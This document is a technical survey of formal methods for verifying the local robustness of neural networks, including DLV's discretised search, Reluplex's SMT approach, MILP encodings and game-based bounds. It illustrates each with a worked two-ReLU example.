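# Formal verification of neural network robustness by exhaustive search, SMT, MILP and two-player games

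## Local robustness and four ways of posing it

Formal verification of a neural network tries to prove, using a program, that the network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. One such requirement is local robustness, which means that the network gives the same label to every input close to a given one. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers proposed four ways of proving it, which recast the problem as an exhaustive search, a question of logical satisfiability, a mixed-integer linear program and a two-player game. The four approaches share most of their definitions.

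### Classifiers, distances and adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as an image written as a list of numbers, computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. In a feed-forward neural network, the computation runs through layers of neurons. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant (the bias) and applies an activation function to the result, z. The activation function in this literature is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is active when z is positive and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. A network of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear. As long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, the scores are a linear function of the input, which is easy to analyse. But the number of linear pieces can be very large, because n neurons allow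 up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive.

Networks that do well on test data can still classify an input differently after a very small change to it. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) shows a traffic sign that a network classifies correctly as "go right or straight" and, after a slight perturbation, as "go left or straight".

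Whether a change to an input counts as small depends on the distance used. The L1 distance between two inputs is the sum of the absolute changes in their coordinates, the L2 distance is the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes), and the L∞ distance is the largest absolute change in any single coordinate. The distance from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2) is 0.6 in L1, about 0.42 in L2 and 0.3 in L∞. For an image, an L∞ limit lets every pixel change by up to the full limit, whereas an L1 limit caps the total change across all pixels.

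*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) defines a network as δ-locally robust at an input x if every input within L∞ distance δ of x receives the same label as x. The inputs within that distance form the region of the claim, and any input in it with a different label is an adversarial example. The property is local because it concerns only inputs near x. Global robustness, which concerns all inputs at once, is harder to prove.

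Researchers verify local robustness rather than full correctness because an image classifier has no formal specification in the usual sense, as Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) explain in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. Ideally the classifier would match the labels that people give, but nobody can write that down as a formula. Huang and colleagues instead assume that the user can mark out a region around an image in which every image must have the same class. The result therefore depends on the region chosen. If the region is too wide, it includes images that really belong to another class, and a correct answer on one of those counts as an adversarial example. Local robustness also does not imply correctness, since a network that misreads a stop sign and every image in the region around it in the same way is locally robust there.

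The maximum safe radius is the distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example. Wu and colleagues point out that finding an adversarial example gives only a loose upper bound on this radius, because a nearer one may exist. Proving robustness for some δ gives a lower bound. A verifier that handles one δ at a time can therefore approximate the radius by binary search between a δ it has proved safe and one it has refuted.

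### Why testing is not enough

One adversarial example disproves a claim of local robustness, but harmless test inputs can't prove the claim unless they cover the whole region. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". The region contains infinitely many real-valued inputs. Digital images take only finitely many values, but there are still too many to test. If each of the 784 pixels in a small image of a digit can change by up to two grey levels in either direction, there are 5⁷⁸⁴ variants, or about 10⁵⁴⁸.

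Search algorithms that steer towards an error are far better at finding one than blind sampling, but a failed search is still weak evidence of robustness. In *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016) retrained a digit classifier on adversarial examples found by one such algorithm. The retrained network was more robust than the original when measured with that algorithm, but not when measured with a second, more accurate one. It had overfitted to the attack used in its training, so anyone who tested it with that attack alone would have wrongly concluded that it had become more robust.

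A verifier has to account for the whole region. It is sound if its "robust" verdict is never wrong, and complete if it decides every query it accepts, given enough time. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but not complete. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) explains that methods usually lose completeness because, to save time, they compute a larger set of outputs than the network can produce. If the extra outputs include a wrong label, the method cannot determine whether the fault lies in the network or the approximation.

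Either way, the verdict is yes or no. Most work on verification still follows this convention, but *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (2025) objects that some violations may be marginal and acceptable while others pose severe risks.

### The example network

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to settle by hand and will do to illustrate each formulation. The inputs x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes

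h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

m = 0.6 − h1 − h2

Here m is the margin, the score of label A minus the score of label B. The label is A if m is positive and B otherwise. The input under study is (0.5, 0.5), where both neurons output 0 and the margin is 0.6, so the label is A. Distances use the L∞ norm, so the region is a square with sides of length 2δ.

Write x1 = 0.5 + a and x2 = 0.5 + b, with a and b between −δ and δ. Then h1 = ReLU(a − b) and h2 = ReLU(a + b), which leaves four cases:

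- Both neurons active: h1 + h2 = 2a, at most 2δ.
- Only h1 active: h1 + h2 = a − b, at most 2δ.
- Only h2 active: h1 + h2 = a + b, at most 2δ.
- Neither active: h1 + h2 = 0.

The sum never exceeds 2δ, and it reaches 2δ at a = δ, b = 0. The smallest margin in the region is therefore 0.6 − 2δ, which is positive exactly when δ is below 0.3. At δ = 0.3 the region includes the point (0.8, 0.5), where h1 = h2 = 0.3, the margin is 0 and the label is B. The maximum safe radius is 0.3. (It is the same in L1 and L2, because neither distance is ever smaller than L∞ and the point (0.8, 0.5) differs from the original in one coordinate only.)

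Even here, random testing can wrongly suggest that the network is robust. For δ = 0.31 it is not robust, but the adversarial examples fill only about 1.6% of the square, so a hundred inputs drawn at random would miss all of them about one time in five.

Interval arithmetic is the sound method that needs the least computation. It computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight; for the lower limit, it does the reverse. In the example, x1 − x2 lies between −2δ and 2δ, so h1 lies between 0 and 2δ, as does h2. Combining the worst cases for h1 and h2 gives a lower bound of 0.6 − 4δ on the margin, and this bound is positive only for δ below 0.15.

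| δ | Smallest margin | Interval bound | Verdict from the interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | robust |
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 | unknown |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | unknown |
| 0.29 | 0.02 | −0.56 | unknown |
| 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.60 | unknown (in fact not robust) |

The bound is correct but pessimistic. The neuron h1 reaches 2δ only when x2 is at its minimum, and h2 only when x2 is at its maximum. Interval arithmetic bounds the two neurons separately, as if each could have its own value of x2, and so certifies only half of the true radius.

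Cutting the region into smaller boxes and bounding each box separately recovers some of the loss. With k equal slices along x2, the provable radius rises to 0.3 × k/(k + 1), which is 0.2 for two slices and 0.25 for five. It approaches 0.3 as k grows but never reaches it. This is practical with two inputs, but with hundreds the number of boxes becomes unmanageable, and the errors also accumulate from layer to layer. The hard part of getting the exact answer is keeping track of which combinations of neuron values can occur together.

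### Work before 2017

Bunel and colleagues credit Zakrzewski with the first method for verifying simple networks with one hidden layer. In 2010, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella brought automatic solvers to the problem in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. Their networks used smooth, S-shaped activation functions, which such solvers handle badly, so they enclosed each function between piecewise linear bounds and gave the solver the resulting abstract network. If the abstract network is safe, so is the real one. A counterexample may be an artefact of the loose bounds, in which case the program tightens them and tries again.

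"Safe" here meant that the output stays within set limits, and the test case was a network that predicts the position of a robot arm from the angles of its six joints. The blog post *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* (2016) notes that the network had three hidden neurons and 141 training examples, which is tiny even for a beginner's tutorial. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) later compared the leading solvers of the time on problems of this kind. According to Katz and colleagues, the approach never handled networks with more than 20 hidden neurons.

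Bastani and colleagues, whose retraining experiment showed the weakness of attack-based testing, worked with much larger networks, including a 23-layer image classifier. Instead of searching all 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU states, they examined only the one that occurs at the original input. Fixing the ReLUs in these states makes the network linear, so they could use a linear program to find the nearest adversarial example among inputs that produce the same states. The distance to that example is an upper bound on the maximum safe radius, since a nearer adversarial example may exist among inputs that produce different states.

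Katz and colleagues add that it is unclear what to do when a ReLU is exactly on the boundary between active and inactive. Both neurons of the example network are on this boundary at (0.5, 0.5), and four linear pieces meet there. Three of them contain an adversarial example at distance 0.3. In the fourth, where both neurons are inactive, the margin is 0.6 throughout, so a linear program confined to that piece would find no adversarial example at any distance.

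### Four questions

Huang and colleagues replace the region with a finite set of points and search all of them for a change of label, continuing layer by layer into the network. An input with a changed label disproves robustness. If they find none, they can conclude that the whole region is robust only by assuming that the label cannot change and change back between neighbouring points.

Katz and colleagues express the existence of an adversarial example as a formula and ask whether it can be satisfied. For the example network, the formula requires that x1 and x2 both lie within δ of 0.5, that h1 and h2 obey their ReLU equations, and that 0.6 − h1 − h2 ≤ 0. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether formulas of this kind have a solution, either finds values for all the variables, which give an adversarial example, or proves that the formula is unsatisfiable, which means that the network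 is robust.

Local robustness can also be posed as an optimization problem, which is to find the smallest margin anywhere in the region. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, wrote each ReLU as a few linear inequalities with one variable restricted to 0 or 1, which turns the whole network into a mixed-integer linear program. They asked only whether such a program has a solution, in order to learn whether a network can ever produce a given kind of output. Local robustness is the special case in which the inputs surround one point and the outputs are the wrong labels. If the program instead minimizes the margin, the sign of the minimum determines whether the network is robust in the region, and a positive minimum also measures how close the network comes to giving a wrong label. For the example network, the minimum is 0.6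 − 2δ, as found by hand.

Wu and colleagues pose robustness as a two-player game and ask for its value. Player I picks a feature, which is one of several disjoint groups of input dimensions, such as a patch of pixels. Player II then changes the input within that feature by a fixed step, and play continues, with Player II aiming for the nearest adversarial example. If Player I cooperates, the value of the game is the maximum safe radius, up to an error that depends on the step size and on a limit to how fast the network's outputs can change. If Player I competes, the value measures how far away Player I can keep adversarial examples by choosing the features. Because the game is too large to solve outright, their algorithms compute lower and upper bounds on its value and narrow the gap as they run. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues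 (2018) therefore class the game as a method with converging bounds, separate from the SMT and mixed-integer methods, which give a definite yes or no on whether a property holds.

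## Exhaustive search over a discretised region

Running an image classifier on every input in the region would prove robustness, but there are far too many inputs. Huang and colleagues instead test a selection of points, and most of their theory is about when these points can represent the rest. They implemented the method in a tool called DLV (Deep Learning Verification), which makes several further simplifications, so a "safe" verdict from DLV is a weaker guarantee than the theorems imply.

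### Manipulations and ladders

The search begins at the original input and moves through the region in steps, which Huang and colleagues call manipulations. In principle a manipulation can be any change that should not affect the label, such as a scratch on the image or a different camera angle. In DLV it adds a fixed amount to some coordinates, subtracts the same amount from others and leaves the rest unchanged. With two coordinates there are eight such manipulations, one to each neighbouring point on a grid, and with d coordinates there are 3ᵈ − 1.

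Each manipulation spans a rectangle with its start and end points at opposite corners. A set of manipulations is valid at a point if their rectangles together surround that point. The four diagonal steps meet this condition, but steps along the axes do not, because their rectangles are only line segments.

A ladder is a sequence of valid steps that begins at the original input and continues until the next step would leave the region. Together, the ladders form a tree that branches at each point into every valid step from there. The region has 0-variation if successive points on every ladder have the same label. If the rectangles along the ladders also cover the whole region, Huang and colleagues call the network safe with respect to the manipulations.

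Safety with respect to a set of manipulations concerns only the points that the search visits. Two theorems connect it with local robustness. Theorem 1 states that if every point in the region has the same label, the network is safe with respect to any set of manipulations, because the ladders visit only points in the region. Theorem 2 states the converse, provided that every manipulation is minimal, which means that no point in its rectangle has a label different from those at both ends.

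Suppose the search finds label A at both ends of every step. If the steps are minimal, every other point in their rectangles also has label A. The rectangles cover the region, so the region is robust. If a step is not minimal, its rectangle may contain points with label B that the search never visits.

Minimality is difficult to check because it is a claim about every point in a rectangle, and a method that could check it directly would make the search largely unnecessary. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is impractical and rely on discreteness instead. Pixel values in a digital image are whole numbers, so no image lies between the two ends of a step of one grey level. They describe their analysis as sound in general and complete for minimal manipulations, but they apply these terms to the search for adversarial examples. In the terms used here, minimality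 makes a "robust" verdict sound.

### Two ways to miss an adversarial example

Take the example network with a region of radius 0.35, which is not robust, and a step of 0.2. The search visits nine points. Their margins are as follows, with a and b again the changes to x1 and x2:

| | a = −0.2 | a = 0 | a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| b = 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| b = −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

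All nine points have label A, so the region has 0-variation. Yet at offset (0.32, 0) both neurons output 0.32, the margin is −0.04 and the label is B.

This adversarial example lies in the strip between the outermost points and the edge of the region. The step across the strip, from (0.2, 0) to (0.4, 0), ends at label B, but (0.4, 0) is outside the region, and the definition of variation excludes the step that takes a ladder out of the region. Requiring manipulations to be minimal does not solve the problem. With a step of 0.19, every manipulation meets the definition of minimal and all nine points still have label A, but the search still misses (0.32, 0). Theorem 2 therefore needs a further condition, such as that the outermost points lie exactly on the edge.

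The search can also miss a change of label between the points it tests. The example network is too simple to show this along a straight line, because its margin is a concave function, so if two points have label A, every point on the line between them does too. Huang and colleagues give an example using a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, which they trained to tell whether a point lies above or below a curve. Around the input (3.59, 1.11), they took a square extending 1.0 in each direction and tested the centre, the corners and the midpoints of the sides. The square contains both classes, but all nine points have the same label, so the network counts as safe with respect to these manipulations.

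### Refinement through the layers

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues repeat the search in the hidden layers, over the neurons' values. In the two-input network, they varied two neurons of the first hidden layer by up to 3.6 and 3.52 and mapped the resulting points back to the input square. One of these points had a different label.

For results in one layer to apply to the previous layer, the two layers' regions and manipulations must be compatible. Definition 6 requires each layer's region around the activations of the original input to cover the previous layer's region when mapped back one layer. Robustness over the region in layer k then implies robustness over the region in layer k − 1. Under Definition 7, a manipulation in layer k − 1 is refinable if a sequence of manipulations in layer k leads from the activations at its start to those at its end. By Theorem 3, if all manipulations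 in layer k − 1 are refinable, safety with respect to the manipulations in layer k implies safety with respect to those in layer k − 1.

The search therefore moves from the starting layer towards the output, in steps that become finer in effect, and stops when it finds a change of label or reaches the last layer. Theorem 3 alone transfers only the weaker kind of safety back to earlier layers. Concluding that the input region is robust also requires the manipulations to be minimal in at least one layer.

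The example network has one hidden layer, with the values h1 and h2. For inputs within 0.35 of the original, each lies between 0 and 0.7. A search of the hidden layer from (0, 0) in steps of 0.2 reaches h1 = 0.2, h2 = 0.4, where the margin is 0 and the label is B. Solving x1 − x2 = 0.2 and x1 + x2 − 1 = 0.4 gives the input (0.8, 0.6), which is inside the region. This is an adversarial example that the search of the input layer missed with the same step size. The hidden-layer search also reaches h1 = h2 = 0.4, where the label is again B, but the corresponding input, (0.9, 0.5), is outside the region, so it does not count.

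Refinement is harder to achieve than this suggests, because Definition 7 applies to every starting point in the region, not only the nine on the grid. The input step from offset (−0.05, 0) to (0.15, 0) takes the hidden values from (0, 0) to (0.15, 0.15), which steps of 0.2 cannot reach. Other starting points need other step sizes. Huang and colleagues found that exact refinement easily led to steps so small that the search became computationally impractical.

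### What the solver does

DLV uses Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, for three tasks, the first of which is choosing a region for the next layer. Z3 checks whether the backward image of a proposed region contains every activation in the previous region, and DLV enlarges the proposed region until it does.

The second task is to choose the steps. Z3 checks a longer formula, which requires that for every activation in the previous region and every manipulation there, the new layer has a sequence of at most h steps that follows the manipulation. DLV adjusts h, the step size and the number of steps until the formula holds.

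When the search changes the values in a hidden layer, DLV must find an input that produces those values so that it can run the network and read off the label. It works backwards one layer at a time. For ReLUs and other piecewise linear functions, it uses Z3 to solve the equations. A sigmoid, the S-shaped function used in older networks, has an inverse that DLV can apply directly. Max-pooling layers discard all but the largest value in each small block, so DLV reuses the other values from the original image and replaces only the largest.

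Several inputs may produce the same hidden values, but they all get the same label, so finding one is enough. If Z3 finds none within the regions of the earlier layers, Huang and colleagues discard the hidden point. Discarding it is safe only if Z3 has checked every possible chain of earlier values. A procedure that keeps only one solution in each layer may miss a valid image that a different choice would have reached.

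### What DLV leaves out

The theorems concern a search of every dimension. DLV does not attempt this, and its simplifications affect a "safe" verdict in different ways.

DLV first restricts the search to a limited number of dimensions. In the starting layer, it selects the neurons whose values are furthest from the layer's average, on the reasoning that these carry the most explicit information. In the following layers, it selects neurons that depend on those already chosen. A "safe" verdict therefore covers only the slice of the region in which the selected neurons vary and the others stay fixed. It doesn't rule out adversarial examples that require changes in other neurons, and almost any change to an image affects many neurons at once.

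Within this slice, DLV divides the dimensions into features and treats the features as independent. With 150 dimensions and one step either way there are 3¹⁵⁰ points, or about 4 × 10⁷¹, whereas thirty features of five dimensions have only 243 points each. But treating the features as independent is valid only if no change of label depends on a combination of them. In the example network, raising h1 alone from 0 to 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.1, and so does raising h2 alone, but raising both gives −0.4, which changes the label. A search that varied each neuron with the other at its original value would miss this change. DLV can also try the features in many different orders using Monte Carlo tree search, a sampling method that converges only as the number of samples goes to infinity.

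Exact refinement takes too much computation, so DLV refines only to a precision ε. The point where the previous layer's manipulation ends only has to lie in the rectangle between two successive hidden points at most ε apart; the hidden steps don't have to end exactly there. The search tests these two points but not the end point, which may have a different label, so Theorem 3 no longer applies. Huang and colleagues set ε to 1.0, the same value as the step, in all the image experiments.

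None of this weakens an "unsafe" verdict, because DLV returns an actual image that anyone can run through the network. In their 2018 survey, Huang and colleagues classify both DLV and the two-player game as methods with converging bounds. They credit later work with ensuring minimality through a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the outputs can change.

### The experiments of 2016 and 2017

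Huang and colleagues ran DLV on a laptop, on networks far larger than any that earlier verifiers had handled. The first network had 600,810 parameters and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The search began in the first hidden layer, where it could change at most 150 of the 21,632 dimensions, each by 1 in either direction. For most images it found a change of label within 100 dimensions, and for some within 30. With the limit set to 40 dimensions, DLV could check the whole network for some images and reported them safe at every layer. Finding an adversarial example took up to several minutes.

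The experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, used a network with 1.25 million parameters and a limit of 500 dimensions. DLV took between a few seconds and 20 minutes per image. In one series, the limit was raised gradually from 25 dimensions, and the label first changed to "truck" at 145.

The largest network was VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The search could change 20,000 dimensions of the second layer. The network classified one street sign as a "bird house" after the search changed 6,346 of these dimensions. DLV reported another sign safe for all 20,000, but these are only about 0.6% of the layer's 3,211,264 dimensions.

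On German traffic signs, the tool took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a 30 speed limit. It took seconds to alter an 80 speed limit sign so that the network classified it as a 30 limit, with 99% confidence.

Huang and colleagues also compared DLV with two attacks on 500 randomly chosen MNIST images. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all pixels at once by ε, in the direction that most increases the network's error. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) uses partial derivatives to find the most influential pixels, and its parameter θ limits how far each may change. DLV searched a single path from the first hidden layer.

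| Method | Setting | Images with an adversarial example | Average L2 distance | Average L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.1 | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.2 | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM | ε = 0.4 | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV | 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV | 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV | 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| JSMA | θ = 0.1 | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
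| JSMA | θ = 0.4 | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

DLV was competitive as an attack, although JSMA found closer adversarial examples more often. On a single image of a 7, DLV found a closer one than JSMA when it searched the input layer with many paths, at an L2 distance of 0.14 against 0.17. DLV did less well as a verifier. When limited to 75 dimensions, it found no adversarial example for almost half the images, but with 450 it found one for nearly all of them. Most failed searches at the lower limit were therefore due to the limit rather than the robustness of the image.

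### The dispute over discretisation

Katz and colleagues objected that a "robust" verdict from this method depends on the assumption that the finite sets of points correctly represent the infinite regions. Their solver, Reluplex, works with real numbers and can rule out "irregularities hiding between the discrete points".

Huang and colleagues answered that discretisation is justified for images because pixels take whole-number values from 0 to 255. They also said it was unclear whether Reluplex, which encodes the full network as one set of constraints, would ever reach practical sizes. Katz and colleagues had demonstrated it on networks with 300 ReLUs, while the MNIST network has 630,016. Huang and colleagues also doubted that continuous spaces brought much benefit, since earlier research had argued that linear behaviour in many dimensions is enough to cause adversarial examples. Such linearity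 may explain why adversarial examples are common, but it gives no reason to think that the label stays the same between two test points.

Katz and colleagues are right about the logic. The two-input network in Huang and colleagues' own paper assigns the same class to nine points but not to every point in the region. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 survey, likewise warns that the method can miss violations unless the discretisation is fine enough, and describes it as best suited to inputs with few dimensions.

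The argument from pixels is sound for a search that changes the input one grey level at a time. DLV's image experiments instead took steps of 1.0 in hidden layers, whose values are not whole numbers between 0 and 255. Even in the comparison that searched the input layer, a pixel could change by 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, the whole range from black to white.

Discreteness also matters because attack algorithms often produce pixel values that are not whole numbers. *DMS* (2024) deals with attacks that stop working when software rounds these values to save the image. A verifier that works with real numbers can likewise reject a network because of an adversarial example that no image file can hold. Its "robust" verdicts are unaffected, because the real-valued region includes every image that a file can hold. Verifiers can also account for discreteness without listing the images. *QVIP* (2022)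 verifies networks that compute with integers by writing the integer inputs and the network as linear constraints for a solver. *FocusBranch* (2026) considers attackers who may alter only a few pixels. It uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each one. Its linear bounds hold for all values that the altered pixels can take, so it needs no grid of values.

The point about scale was fair in 2017. When Katz and colleagues gave Z3 whole networks of 300 ReLUs, it solved none of eight simple queries within four hours each. But whole-network methods have since improved a great deal. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that verification remains NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every case, but describes rapid progress by verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which propagate bounds on every neuron. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification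 at the Software Level* (2025), the difficulty now begins beyond a few million neurons. The MNIST network is well below that size, unlike VGG16. But DLV handled VGG16 only by leaving most of the network's dimensions unchanged, and Huang and colleagues themselves call the complexity of full verification prohibitive for larger images.

### Finite sets that a computer can list

Exhaustive search gives a complete proof when the possible inputs are finite and few enough to test one by one. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, met this condition by adding a layer in front of the network that rounds every input to the nearest point on a fixed grid. The original network then receives only grid points, so testing all of them covers every possible input.

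In the example network, such a layer might round each offset to the nearest multiple of 0.2. Inputs within 0.35 of the original then round to 25 points instead of nine, because any offset beyond 0.3 becomes 0.4. The network labels one of these points, (0.4, 0), as B, so the search correctly reports that the rounded network is not robust. Rounding also removes the problem at the edge, because the list includes every grid point that some input in the region rounds to, even if that point lies outside the region.

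Jia and Rinard tested the idea on aircraft collision avoidance, where a network with five inputs replaces a large lookup table. The table's grid has 860,672 points. Running a network of seven layers with 100 neurons each on all of them took 0.87 seconds, and the resulting outputs can be used to check any number of properties. ReluVal, a verifier based on interval arithmetic, took 171 seconds to check a single property of the unrounded network. The rounding made the network about 2% slower to run. Because the check runs the same program the aircraft would use, it also accounts for rounding errors in the arithmetic, which many verifiers ignore. The method depends on having few inputs, because each additional one multiplies the number of grid points.

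Restricting the kind of change also keeps the set small. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) considers twelve transformations of an image, including several kinds of blurring. Each depends on a few parameters, and only finitely many critical values of these need testing. The number of tests grows polynomially with the size of the image, so a full check is feasible, but it doesn't cover other kinds of change.

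Language models take sequences of tokens, which are already discrete. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They then ran each model on all 16.8 million possible sequences to establish its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the models. This was not feasible for longer sequences. A proof that used knowledge of the network's internal workings needed about four million times fewer operations but guaranteed an accuracy of only 95.3%.

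The most recent examples are in *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi et al., 2026), which verifies networks that a language model wrote directly from a specification, without training. One network performs five operations on pairs of 8-bit numbers, and checking all 327,680 inputs took 4.5 seconds. The paper also proves that no rounding occurs, whatever the order of addition, if the absolute values of the terms in each neuron's sum add up to at most 2²⁴, counted in units of the smallest step between possible values. An exhaustive run on one machine is then conclusive for every machine that uses standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic.

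For larger sets of inputs, Bhattacharjee and colleagues could not check every input individually. A network that validates 16-digit card numbers has 10¹⁶ possible inputs, but these lead to only 145 distinct intermediate states, so they checked the states instead, which took a tenth of a second. For a network that detects check in chess, they used an SMT solver. These shortcuts rely on the regular weights of a deliberately designed network, and trained image classifiers seldom have comparable structure.

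## Satisfiability solving with ReLU constraints: Reluplex

Katz and colleagues check whether a formula that describes an adversarial example has a solution, so they don't need a grid. General-purpose SMT solvers could not handle networks with hundreds of ReLUs. Reluplex is an SMT solver with ReLUs built into its arithmetic, so it can often avoid considering each ReLU's active and inactive cases separately.

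### How an SMT solver divides the work

An SMT solver combines a Boolean engine, which handles "and", "or" and "not", with a theory solver, which handles one kind of mathematics, here linear arithmetic over the real numbers. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) illustrates this with the formula "x ≥ 10, and either x < 0 or y ≥ 0". The solver first replaces each inequality with a true-or-false variable, which gives "p, and either q or r". The Boolean engine might start by making p and q true. The theory solver finds that the corresponding inequalities, x ≥ 10 and x < 0, contradict each other. The solver records that p and q cannot both be true, and the Boolean engine tries making p and r true and q false. The theory solver then finds values that work, such as x = 10 and y = 0, so the formula is satisfiable. If the Boolean engine runs out of combinations, the formula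 is unsatisfiable.

The theory solver only has to check whether a list of inequalities can all hold at once, which is computationally easy. The weighted sums in a network can be written as such a list, but a ReLU cannot, because h = ReLU(z) means that either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Each ReLU therefore adds an "or" to the formula, and the Boolean engine may have to try every combination of active and inactive neurons. With 300 ReLUs there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

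The example network has four combinations, so a solver that rules out one at a time needs four calls to the theory solver to prove robustness.

Reluplex gives the ReLUs to the theory solver. Kuper, Katz and colleagues (2018) call this approach lazy in *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks*, because the solver keeps each ReLU as a single constraint and splits it into two cases only when necessary.

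### The simplex method

Reluplex extends George Dantzig's 1947 simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. Simplex gives each linear expression its own variable, so that x + y ≥ 0 becomes the equation s = x + y and the bound s ≥ 0. The equations form the tableau. The variable on the left of each equation is basic, and the variables on the right are non-basic. Simplex also stores a current value for every variable, initially 0. These values always satisfy the equations, but they may violate the bounds.

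Two operations change this state. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recomputes the basic variables that depend on it. A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by solving the basic variable's equation for the non-basic variable and substituting the result into the other equations. This rearranges the tableau without changing its solutions.

When a basic variable is out of bounds, simplex searches that variable's equation for a non-basic variable that can move in a helpful direction without leaving its own bounds. It pivots the two, then updates the first variable to bring it back to its bound. This may push another variable out of bounds, so the repairs continue. If every variable is within its bounds, the current values are a solution. If a variable is out of bounds and no non-basic variable in its equation can move in a helpful direction, there is no solution.

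*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* gives the example of x + y ≥ 0, −x − 2y ≥ 2 and −x + y ≥ 1, with left-hand sides s1, s2 and s3. Two pivots turn s3 = −x + y into s3 = −3s1 − 2s2. Since s1 is at least 0 and s2 is at least 2, s3 is at most −4, but the third inequality requires it to be at least 1, so the inequalities have no solution. The coefficients in the equation also give a way to check this by hand, because adding three times the first inequality and twice the second to the third gives 0 ≥ 5.

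Simplex could in principle repeat the same sequence of steps forever. One way to prevent this is Bland's rule, which puts the variables in a fixed order and always picks the first suitable one.

### The rules of Reluplex

Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables. The backward-facing variable, here z, holds the weighted sum from the previous layer, and the forward-facing variable, h, passes the neuron's output to the next layer. The only nonlinear conditions in the network are then those of the form h = ReLU(z). Reluplex allows the current values to violate these conditions temporarily, just as simplex allows them to violate bounds, and repairs the violations step by step.

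It keeps the simplex rules for bounds and adds five rules for ReLUs:

- Update_b sets z to the current value of h, provided that z is non-basic and h is not negative.
- Update_f sets h to ReLU(z), provided that h is non-basic.
- PivotForRelu makes z or h non-basic if it is currently basic, so that an update becomes possible.
- ReluSplit divides the query into two cases, z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0, if the bounds on z still allow both signs.
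- ReluSuccess reports a solution when all variables are within their bounds and all ReLU conditions hold.

Suppose that z = −1 and h = 2. Reluplex can repair this with either Update_b, which changes z to 2 and makes the neuron active, or Update_f, which changes h to 0 and leaves the neuron inactive.

Repairs alone might never end, since correcting a ReLU can push a variable out of bounds, and bringing it back within bounds can break the same ReLU again. Katz and colleagues' implementation therefore counts the repairs and pivots for each ReLU and splits only those whose count reaches five, a limit that worked well in their experiments. The solver repairs broken ReLUs only when every variable is within its bounds.

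### A query solved by pivots alone

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and one output y. The weighted sums are z1 = x and z2 = −x, and the output is y = h1 + h2, where h1 and h2 are the ReLU outputs. The query is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. It can, because the output equals the input in this range, but Reluplex has to find a solution from the equations.

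The initial tableau has three equations:

s1 = z1 − x

s2 = z2 + x

s3 = y − h1 − h2

The bounds force s1, s2 and s3 to be 0, so the equations describe the network. All values start at 0, so y is too small.

| Step | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Update y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
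| 2. Pivot s3 with h1, update s3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Update_b on the first ReLU | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
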